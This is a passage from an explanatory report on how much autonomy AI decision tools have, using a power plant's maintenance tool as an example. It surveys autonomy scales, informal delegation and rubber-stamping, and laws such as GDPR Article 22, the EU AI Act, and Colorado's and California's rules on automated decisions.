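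The word "new" makes the definition useful at the plant. Suppose a manager signs a memo in January approving all postponements of less than two weeks, and in March the tool postpones a job by ten days. The manager approved this in a sense, but nobody made a new decision about that job, so the tool acted alone. The written statement of the tool's autonomy level therefore has to cover standing approvals as well as clicks.

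### Checking an output before it takes effect

None of these scales tells a plant which level to choose. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC offer a starting point in a model with two axes, the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. The axes divide AI systems into four regions:

| | People decide with AI's help | AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: tools that help to design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: control and protection algorithms that use AI |
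| **Failure has little or no direct effect** | Region 1: the turbine tool as an adviser | Region 2: the turbine tool if it changes the schedule itself |

The turbine tool's two positions follow from its permissions. If the plant also used the tool on pumps that serve a safety system, the tool would move from region 1 to region 3 without any change in what it may do.

A system belongs in region 3 rather than region 4 if people can verify its outputs before anyone acts on them. The regulators add that verification in region 4 may be technically possible but take too long. A human signature is therefore not enough to put a system in region 3. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, but they could not have verified them in 1.2 seconds each.

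Before buying a tool, a plant can calculate whether its staff will have time to check the recommendations. Suppose the tool issues 60 recommendations every Monday, the schedule closes on Wednesday evening, and the engineer has ten hours free for checking before then. At 20 minutes each, the engineer can check 30. The other 30 will take effect unchecked, or the engineer will have to check all 60 at 10 minutes each. The plant could close the schedule later, assign a second engineer, or limit the number of postponements the tool may recommend to what people can check. Otherwise, the tool has more authority than the word "recommends" suggests.

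In region 3, the main danger is an error that nobody notices, so the regulators want robust verification of every output. They also warn of common-cause failure, where one flaw affects several reactor sites because they all use the same system. In region 4, where people can't check in time, either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it fails.

Reversibility also affects the choice. Safin and Balta point out that it depends on the action, not on who approved it. An engineer's approval doesn't make a postponement easier to undo. If crews can open the bearing in any week, the plant can reverse a bad postponement as soon as someone notices it. If they can reach the bearing only during an outage, a postponement past the autumn outage stands until the next one.

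If staff undo a share *u* of the errors that take effect before they do harm, the earlier formula, *e*(1 − *c*), becomes *e*(1 − *c*)(1 − *u*), the rate of harmful errors. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases for both bearings and air filters. On bearings it only advises, but a hurried engineer catches just a quarter of the errors and nobody can undo the rest, which leaves 15 harmful errors. On filters it acts alone, but a pressure gauge shows clogging early enough for staff to undo 60% of the errors, which leaves 8. The tool therefore causes fewer harmful errors on filters, where it has more autonomy, and a failed bearing also costs more.

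Opacity matters mainly because it affects *c*. It matters little for ExxonMobil's data repairs, which staff can quickly check against reliable records, and much more for field reports and bearings, which have no such check.

Plants can also put limits on a model they don't understand. The three regulators suggest that conventional software could restrict an AI system's outputs to a safe range, so that people can rely on the wider system rather than the AI alone. In 2024 they knew of no method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. At the plant, a few lines of ordinary code could reject any postponement beyond the manufacturer's maximum service interval. Any engineer could read this code, and it would limit the harm from bad advice, though it wouldn't improve the advice itself.

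### The same screen at different levels

The engineer's screen might show a job number, the words "postpone to October" and a button marked "Accept". In one version of the software, clicking the button records that the engineer agrees, and a planner later opens the schedule and moves the job. In another, clicking the button moves the job. The engineer sees the same screen in both. The versions differ in the software's access rights, and a programmer could change one into the other in an afternoon.

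The table compares these two versions with a third that moves jobs without asking and keeps a log.

| Scale | Recommends only | Acts after approval | Acts alone and keeps a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 4 | 5 | 7 if it alerts the engineer, 8 if the engineer has to look |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Suggests a decision, a person acts | Suggests a decision, the tool acts | Decides and acts |
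| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Level 1 or 2 | Between levels 2 and 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | Operator or approver | Operator or approver | Observer |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3 | A3 if supervised, otherwise A4 |
| Safin and Balta, reach only | Read-only | Changes records | Changes records |
| Zhao and colleagues | Copilot | Supervised operator | Bounded closed loop |

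The nuclear scale has no clear place for software that carries out a change after a person approves it. At level 2 a person vets the recommendation and carries it out, and at level 3 the algorithm makes the decision. If an engineer approves a change and the software then makes it, the plant could argue for either level, and would have reason to prefer level 2.

The two versions with an "Accept" button can share a level on the scale of user roles, because Feng and colleagues classify systems by who leads the work. If the engineer plans the week's maintenance and consults the tool about one doubtful bearing, the engineer is an operator. The engineer becomes an approver, three levels higher, if the tool draws up the whole list and the engineer signs it. This shift could happen without any change to the code, because the engineer stopped making a plan first.

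Requiring a person's approval lowers the risk only if that person might refuse. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver's role for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that disengaged users may start "rubber stamping". They also describe two agents that can earn money, one that acts alone and one that needs a simple approval, and judge their risks to be similar.

### The objection to levels

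The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, rejected autonomy levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The report drew on many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels. The task force's chairmen called them "not particularly helpful" to designers and even "counter-productive". They thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Levels also wrongly implied that machine intelligence comes in discrete steps, and that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. For example, no single level describes a flight in which a drone travels to an area by itself, needs a person to identify what it sees there, and returns by itself if it loses its radio link.

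The Board thought the armed forces made too little use of proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing, so it was not arguing for caution.

Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, or how well a system can manage without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capability and permission that Zheng and colleagues drew 13 years later.

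*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it treats human control as whatever automation leaves over. Shneiderman thinks designers should aim for a lot of both automation and control. The maintenance tool could search 20 years of repair records automatically, then let the engineer change any assumption and see how the recommendation changes. That would give the engineer more automation and more control than a paper logbook. Even Sheridan, who co-invented the scale, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

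*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* cites another criticism, from Dekker and Woods, that lists of levels make automation look like simple substitution, in which a machine takes over a task and the work around it stays the same. At the plant, software that moves jobs after approval saves a planner some typing, but nobody then opens the schedule and notices jobs that have been postponed repeatedly.

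Designers can avoid much of this criticism by setting a level for each function and condition rather than one for the whole system. Parasuraman and colleagues had already separated the functions in 2000. The Board's replacement allocates tasks between person and computer and lets the allocation vary with the phase of the mission, which is much the same idea without numbered levels. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes how conditions work in cars with conditional automation, which handle all driving within defined scenarios and return control when a person needs to intervene. The paper's own framework defines each level by the actions available to the automation, which is more precise than a label.

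Designers can also lower a system's level of autonomy after trying a higher one. Voyager, a program for exploring data, fully specified the charts it showed to users. Its successor, Voyager 2, specified them only in part and let users edit the rest to suit their own preferences. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) uses this change to argue that the right level depends on the task, the users and the circumstances. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) also warns against automating as much as possible, but defends using levels to distinguish recommender systems from decision-support systems.

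Some of the objections still hold. Levels do not identify who is responsible for an outcome, a criticism David Kaber of North Carolina State University discusses in a review covered by EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and want research to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. A plant can therefore use levels to state what it permits, but it can't use them to predict how the engineer will behave and has to measure that separately.

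For the maintenance tool, a plant that set permissions by job might arrive at something like this:

| Job | Can the engineer check in time? | Can staff undo a mistake? | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an air filter | Yes, from the pressure gauge | Usually, within days | Move the job and alert the engineer |
| Service a bearing that crews can reach at any time | Only with about 20 minutes of research | Yes, if someone notices wear | Recommend, with a planner changing the schedule |
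| Service a bearing that crews can reach only in an outage | Only with about 20 minutes of research | No, until the next outage | Show readings and repair history |
| Service a pump that supports a safety system | Not with the checks planned for turbine parts | Perhaps not before it is needed | Nothing |

The plant would then add conditions. For example, after a technician replaces a vibration sensor, the tool might only show readings for the bearings that the new sensor monitors until the engineer has compared it with another instrument. The same restriction could apply when readings fall outside the range in the training data. Under these rules the tool has three levels of permission in one turbine hall, and its level for a given bearing can drop overnight because someone replaced a sensor.

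## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

The plant's rules list its tool's permissions, but a court or regulator can consider more than such a list. Several laws apply once software has enough influence over a decision, even if the company using it calls it decision support. These laws differ on how much influence is enough and who has to prove it.

Most of these laws protect people from unfair decisions about loans, jobs or benefits, so they wouldn't cover a postponed bearing service. The plant can still learn from them, because legislators and judges have had to specify what a person must do before a signature counts as a decision.

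### A credit score that settles the loan

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

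A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person signs it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 rejected token involvement and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the decisions.

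The Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The Court required a decision, fully automated processing and a significant effect on the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's software did this without human involvement. For the effect, it relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

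The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have rights against the bank but not against the agency, even though only the agency could explain the score.

The court did not define "draws strongly". As with the police tool HART, frequent agreement between staff and the score doesn't alone establish deference. To show independent judgement, a bank would need records of what else its staff examined, ideally including cases where applicants with low scores received loans.

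### Minor roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. An annex lists the uses that count, among them hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

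- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A program that converts CVs into a common format could be exempt from high-risk status, but one that scores the applicants could not, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance to predict their performance at work.

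Developers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, and must document their reasoning before they put the system on the market. They base this judgment on the system's intended purpose, which makes the exemption vulnerable to informal delegation. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, but it is unclear whether habitually deferring to the system would count as such a change.

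If a system does count as high-risk, Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. These duties mainly concern design, so a developer could provide a very good override function that reviewers never use. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

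These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. It defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A loan officer who adds nothing to a credit score is therefore unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. A complaints team that looks at the case only after the bank has refused the loan is also unlikely to count, because the involvement has to be in "the taking of the decision".

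The Act doesn't list the steps a reviewer must take, although ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Without meaningful involvement, a decision counts as solely automated. The Act still permits most such decisions as long as the company tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

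### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone into more detail about what a company has to prove. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, that companies use to "materially influence" such decisions. The definition has two parts, and an output must satisfy both:

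1. The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, which means more than a negligible one.
2. The output affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying.

The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If the law covered decisions about the power plant's bearings, the line would fall roughly between a screen of vibration readings and a recommendation to postpone.

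The second part is about cause and effect, which nobody can observe directly in a single case. An employer knows whom a manager hired after seeing the scores, but not whom the manager would have hired without them. The state's rules therefore presume that the output mattered unless the company shows otherwise.

The attorney general adopted those rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes material influence if a system produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding:

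- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject

Evidence that the company made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for deciding whether an output's role is negligible. Under Standard 1, a factor was negligible only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact", and it did not become negligible just because other factors weighed more. Standard 2 treated any factor that was not substantial as negligible, and an output could be negligible if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The department chose Standard 2 for its revised draft in October, and the rebuttal evidence in the adopted rules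 follows it closely.

Suppose an employer gives each candidate up to 90 points for interviews and work samples and up to 10 for an AI score. Ana gets 80 points from the interviewers and 4 from the software, for a total of 84. Ben gets 79 and 9, for a total of 88, and is hired. Ana would have won by a point without the software, so its score affected the outcome and meets the second part of the definition. Under Standard 1 it would almost certainly meet the first part too. Under Standard 2 the employer could argue that the score was negligible because the interviewers' marks played a far larger role, even though the score decided who got the job.

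### The hiring manager's evidence

In a hiring example from Colorado's adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. Colorado still presumes that the score materially influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut this presumption "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no evidence to rebut it with.

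The manager in the first version may have done everything right and still fail for lack of notes. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision about a candidate. Employers instead tracked how fast recruiters worked.

Many employers fall between the two versions. Suppose 200 people apply, the software ranks them, and the manager carefully interviews the top ten. The employer can show independent analysis for those ten, but nobody read the other 190 applications. The August draft covered this case by extending the presumption to outputs that narrow the options or screen what the manager sees. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in its guide to the draft, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, that this description fits most screening tools in applicant-tracking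 systems. If the adopted rule works the same way, an employer might rebut the presumption for the rejected finalists but not for the applicant ranked 60th.

When the law covers a decision, the employer has to give notice that it uses the system and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part the system played. Coverage does not make the decision unlawful. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required a description of any human reviewer's role. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the automated score carried the same weight as the interviewers' scores. An employer can say this honestly only if it knows how its managers use the score.

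A rejected candidate can also correct personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the principal factors behind its output. Companies don't have to disclose source code or model weights, but if a model is opaque even to its developer, the employer may still be unable to name those factors reliably. According to Staney, the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the review, which the employer must complete within 45 days.

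### Adopted rules that nobody can enforce yet

The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Staney reported on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final. Enforcement also depends on a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an earlier Colorado AI law that the legislature has since replaced. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

An order of 27 April from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any replacement law. It gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of the rules to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The state can't act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* says these violations are protected from both penalties and investigation, so the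 state can't pursue them later.

xAI has until 17 December to file if the deadline runs from the adoption on 19 November, and longer if it doesn't. The court would have to rule by 18 December for the protected period to end by New Year's Day, so the law will very probably take effect before anyone can enforce it. Once it can be enforced, only the attorney general can bring a case, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

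### California's higher threshold

California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business meets this standard when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

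The hiring manager who interviews everyone is clearly involved in the decision, so California's rules would not apply. Colorado's law covers the employer by default, and the employer has to produce evidence to show otherwise. Both states' rules cover an employer that hires straight from the top of the list, though California's apply only if the employer is large enough or handles enough personal data to fall under the state's privacy law.

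California and Colorado differ more over the choice between Ana and Ben. In California, the software's score could determine who gets the job without bringing the employer under the rules, because the managers analysed other information and could have chosen either candidate. California's test concerns what the person did, while Colorado's also concerns how the output affected the decision, although Standard 2 reduces this difference.

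California's rules cover more kinds of technology than Colorado's. According to the National Law Review, even a calculator or spreadsheet can fall under California's rules if it replaces human decision-making. Colorado excludes calculators, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. California's approach fits the evidence from Cigna better, because Cigna's doctors stopped checking a plain list of rules.

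### The dispute over the threshold

Business groups wanted Colorado's threshold to be closer to California's. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that covering any factor that is more than negligible sets a much lower threshold. It warned that unclear wording could disrupt routine business and leave companies with conflicting duties in different states. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, supported Standard 2. It argued that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output involved in a credit decision as material, even when independent factors drove the result.

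In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) makes a sharper objection on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The October draft presumed that a tool's output influenced a decision only if the decision was "consistent with" that output. Crenshaw says this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool. Employers would then have less reason to pay for human review.

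The statistical point is correct. If a recruiter and a tool each judge 90% of candidates correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of candidates even when the recruiter never sees the tool's output.

There is still a case for keeping the presumption. A rejected candidate can't know what the manager read or how long it took, but the employer can record both, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. The incentive argument is also weaker than it looks, because an employer that documents its review falls outside the law.

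Crenshaw wanted the department to drop the consistency condition and rely on the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent work. Staney's account of the adopted rule doesn't include that condition. If the department did remove it and kept the rest, the presumption now covers more decisions, because any score the manager sees triggers it.

On the other side, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules, and EPIC testified at the October hearing. The best argument for a low threshold is that companies can easily avoid a high one. If any real human involvement takes a system outside the law, a company can appoint a reviewer and decide for itself that the review is real. Rejected applicants may then never learn that they had anything to challenge. Green's warning that oversight policies can shield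 agencies from accountability applies here too.

Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits for hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard only if its output is used alone, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that judges its tool to be below the threshold doesn't have to publish anything.

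A low threshold also has a drawback. If nearly every rejection comes with a notice about software, people may stop reading the notices, and employers may accept that the law covers them and send form letters instead of improving their reviews. Colorado compromises by starting with a low threshold and rewarding employers who can prove they reviewed the case. Whether this works depends mostly on how much proof the attorney general demands, which no case has tested yet.

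### Can a clinician check the reason?

US medical law comes closest to addressing opacity itself. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

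The colonoscopy software that marks suspected polyps fails the first condition because it analyses images. The fourth condition matters for programs that work from patient records. One program might recommend against a drug and show the doctor the patient's kidney result and the guideline against using the drug at that level, so the doctor can read both and disagree. A neural network might reach the same recommendation from 400 entries in the record but show only a confidence score, leaving the doctor no reasons to review.

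The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the condition in guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. The software should also show the relevant information about the patient and point out anything missing. Doctors need time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify. The FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but such software must still let the doctor review the basis for the recommendation.

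The guidance doesn't require a doctor to retrace every calculation, so a complex model could pass if its developer presents a genuine basis for each recommendation. A general description of a neural network and its accuracy would be a weak substitute because it doesn't address the individual patient.

An opaque model that fails the condition counts as a medical device. It isn't banned, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. This is sensible, because the law can rely partly on the doctor only when the doctor can check the advice. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the software works. The plant could likewise demand much stronger evidence about the model behind its bearing recommendations wherever an engineer can't check them.

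The FDA's condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do, and a busy doctor can ignore a good explanation. Colorado's rebuttal evidence concerns what the decision-maker did, but it depends on there having been enough other information to analyse. To satisfy both, a company would have to keep records of the system's design and of each review.

### Records for each test

| Test | What has to be settled | Record that would help |
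|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the company drew strongly on the score | Outcomes at each score level, with the other evidence staff used |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether a person was meaningfully involved before the decision took effect, and how far profiling led to it | Dated notes of what the reviewer examined and had power to change |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system has only a minor role and profiles nobody | The developer's written assessment, compared with how customers use the system |
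| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the people in charge can understand, override and stop the system | Design documents and trials with the actual reviewers |
| Colorado, material influence | Whether the decision-maker saw the output and, if so, whether other evidence rebuts its influence | Logs of who saw the score, interview notes, time available, and proof of authority and expertise |
| Colorado, meaningful human review | Whether a trained person considered the primary evidence and did not default to the output | The review file, including the principal factors behind the output |
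| California, human involvement | Whether a person understood the output, analysed it with other relevant information and could change the decision | Training records, case notes and a written grant of authority |
| FDA, independent review | Whether the software lets a clinician review the basis of each recommendation | The explanation and patient data on screen, with tests of whether clinicians can use them |

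## Writing the intended autonomy level into the design

To rebut Colorado's presumption, an employer needs managers with the time to review a candidate and the authority to disagree with a score. The power plant's engineer needs the same time and authority to check a postponement, and both depend largely on choices the plant makes before it installs the tool. Someone should therefore write down the intended autonomy level before anyone trains the model or designs the screens.

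### What a late change costs

In an afternoon, a programmer could change the plant's advisory tool to move jobs by itself, but redoing all the work that assumed the tool only gave advice would take much longer.

The amount of testing a model needs depends on its intended autonomy level. Suppose the plant can tolerate 5 errors taking effect in every 1,000 recommendations. If an engineer catches three-quarters of the errors, the model can be wrong in up to 20 cases per 1,000. Without the engineer, the limit is 5. If the model makes no mistakes in *n* test cases, and the cases are independent and typical of the plant's work, the plant can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p* when (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 149 cases for the 2% limit with the engineer and 598 for the 0.5% limit without. Real models make some mistakes, so real tests would have to be longer. The plant may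 also wait months to learn whether each recommendation about a bearing was right.

Developers need to know the intended level of autonomy before testing, when they collect data. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that developers can gather enough representative data to train and test a system only if they have a precise account of how people will operate it.

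The level of autonomy also affects how much assurance a tool needs. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without verifying it, the paper proposes that the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. By that rule, an exempt tool needs qualification once reviewers stop checking its outputs, even if the software hasn't changed.

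An advisory tool needs a screen that shows engineers the evidence and enough engineers to read it, while a tool that acts alone needs alarms and someone on shift who can take over. If the plant changes the autonomy level after hiring and training people, it may have the wrong staff. An early choice can also affect a company's legal position, because developers who claim the AI Act's exemption for systems with minor roles must document their reasoning before putting a system on the market.

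The SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from an EU-funded aviation project, advises designers to consider as early as possible how people will coordinate with an AI tool, because it may be "too late or expensive" to scrap a final design. Adelard likewise recommends that developers start by exploring which tasks and roles the AI and the people will have.

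### Describing the work as well as the software

Developers can do this in a concept of operations, an early document in which they set out what a system is for, who does what, and how people can intervene. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC cite a 1998 guide to such documents from the engineering standards body IEEE. They suggest that a description of an AI system cover:

- the capability that the AI should provide
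- which functions, roles and responsibilities go to the AI and which to people
- new functions, roles and responsibilities that arise because of the AI
- how people interact with the AI
- how far people can intervene in its operation

A plant is most likely to neglect the new roles. After the maintenance tool arrives, someone has to report every replaced sensor to the person who runs the tool, keep the tool's limits up to date, and notice if the engineer's checks are getting shorter. The three regulators advise that designers who give a function to a machine should allow for the monitoring a person must then do. They consider this particularly important for AI because it is uncertain how to identify its limitations and faults reliably.

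EASA expects the concept of operations to include step-by-step scenarios, including cases where the system isn't performing as expected. It also wants developers to list every type of user with their expected training, and to document how users contributed to the design. For instance, an engineer who has planned bearing work for ten years might point out that the oil laboratory's results arrive on Tuesdays, a day after the tool makes its recommendations.

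The document should also explain how people take over from the AI. The three regulators want designers to consider how someone will notice the need to intervene, how control passes to a person, and when the AI may resume control. At the plant, for example, the tool might stop working on a Monday morning, and the engineer would have to plan the week without it. Adelard thinks conventional software is unlikely to be able to replace a failed AI component, so the backup is usually a person.

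That person must still know how to do the work. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) asks developers to examine whether users could take over at short notice and whether they would still be able to in the long term. It also warns that people can come to depend on an AI system so heavily that they can no longer shut it down in practice.

The plant can make a takeover less urgent by choosing a safe default. If a job keeps its original date until the engineer approves a postponement, crews will service the bearing on time even if the tool fails or the engineer is ill. They may do some unnecessary work that week as a result.

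### Delegation that somebody intended

Poretschkin and colleagues wrote their guideline for developers and auditors mainly at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They require any delegation of decision-making authority to an AI application to be "explicitly defined and intended", and say that it should generally not happen secretly. Informal delegation doesn't meet the first requirement, even when nobody is hiding it, because it isn't explicitly defined.

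The catalogue has four levels of autonomy: human control, human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. A developer picks one, justifies the choice, and explains what it means in practice. The developer must then document how people check outputs, when they can correct or reject them, who has permission to do so, and what knowledge those people need.

Poretschkin and colleagues also want the developer to explain how these measures help achieve the chosen level, which is harder to do with stock phrases. For example, "The engineer approves every postponement" only restates the plan, while "The approval button stays inactive until the engineer has opened the oil analysis" describes a measure that might help the plan succeed, although an engineer could open the file without reading it.

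Poretschkin and colleagues recognise that users who overestimate what a system can do may supervise it too little, so that it runs at "a higher level of autonomy than originally intended". Their main remedy is to inform and educate users. That would have done little for the Polish job counsellors, many of whom knew how to override their tool but lacked the time.

The catalogue also has a gap in its first step, where developers rate how strongly an application influences what people perceive or do. If the influence is low, they can skip the detailed questions about autonomy. A route planner gets a low rating, and a plant might rate its maintenance tool the same way because the tool only offers advice. But a strong influence over a long period calls for a high rating, which would fit a tool whose recommendations an engineer follows every week for years. The plant therefore has to predict how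 the engineer will respond to the tool's advice before it can decide whether to examine that question in detail.

### Levels in aviation

EASA assigns every AI system a level during design. Its scale builds on the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, and adds the user's authority, meaning the ability to decide without the AI system's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
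|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts, but the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts with some independence, and the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it when an alert shows the need | Limited |
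| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The level helps determine which of EASA's objectives the developer must meet. If a system's functions reach different levels, the highest applies to the whole system, and a developer in doubt should assume the higher one. The level stays the same in operation, even when the system is doing less than it could.

Under this scheme, the permissions suggested earlier would put the whole maintenance tool at level 2A or 2B because they allow it to move air-filter jobs by itself, although it only advises on bearings. The plant could avoid this by leaving filters out, which would put the tool at level 1B. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that engineering standards call for technology that is as simple as possible, and a pressure gauge with a fixed threshold can show when a filter needs replacing.

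The plant can still vary the tool's permissions below a fixed level. The level determines how much evidence developers need for the most the tool can ever do. On a particular day the tool may have to do less, for instance because a technician has just replaced a sensor.

In the table, "full authority" describes what users can do, so a user who approves everything without looking still formally has it. In the conference paper, EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

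EASA is still developing these rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. In June 2026, it released a proposed new issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026) that extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August.

### What the specification should cover

The specification should begin by stating the decision precisely. For example, "whether a scheduled service on a turbine bearing can wait past its due date" is better than "supports maintenance planning", which could cover many different decisions. EASA also suggests asking what a system should not be used for. The three regulators give the example of a camera system that monitors an auxiliary building for fire. They advise considering the new conditions and the model's limitations before reusing it in a room of safety-related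 equipment. If the specification lists excluded uses, someone has to approve a change before the tool is used for any of them. At Cigna, by contrast, managers could extend their claims software to another test just by adding it to a list.

The next entry states what the tool may do without a new human decision. It should include actions that don't look like decisions. If the tool scans 500 jobs and shows the engineer 30, it has in effect decided that nobody will consider postponing the other 470.

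The specification then names the records that the reviewer must consult besides the tool's output. At least one should come from a source the tool doesn't use, because a faulty sensor could otherwise mislead both the tool and the reviewer. A technician's inspection notes would do if the tool doesn't use them.

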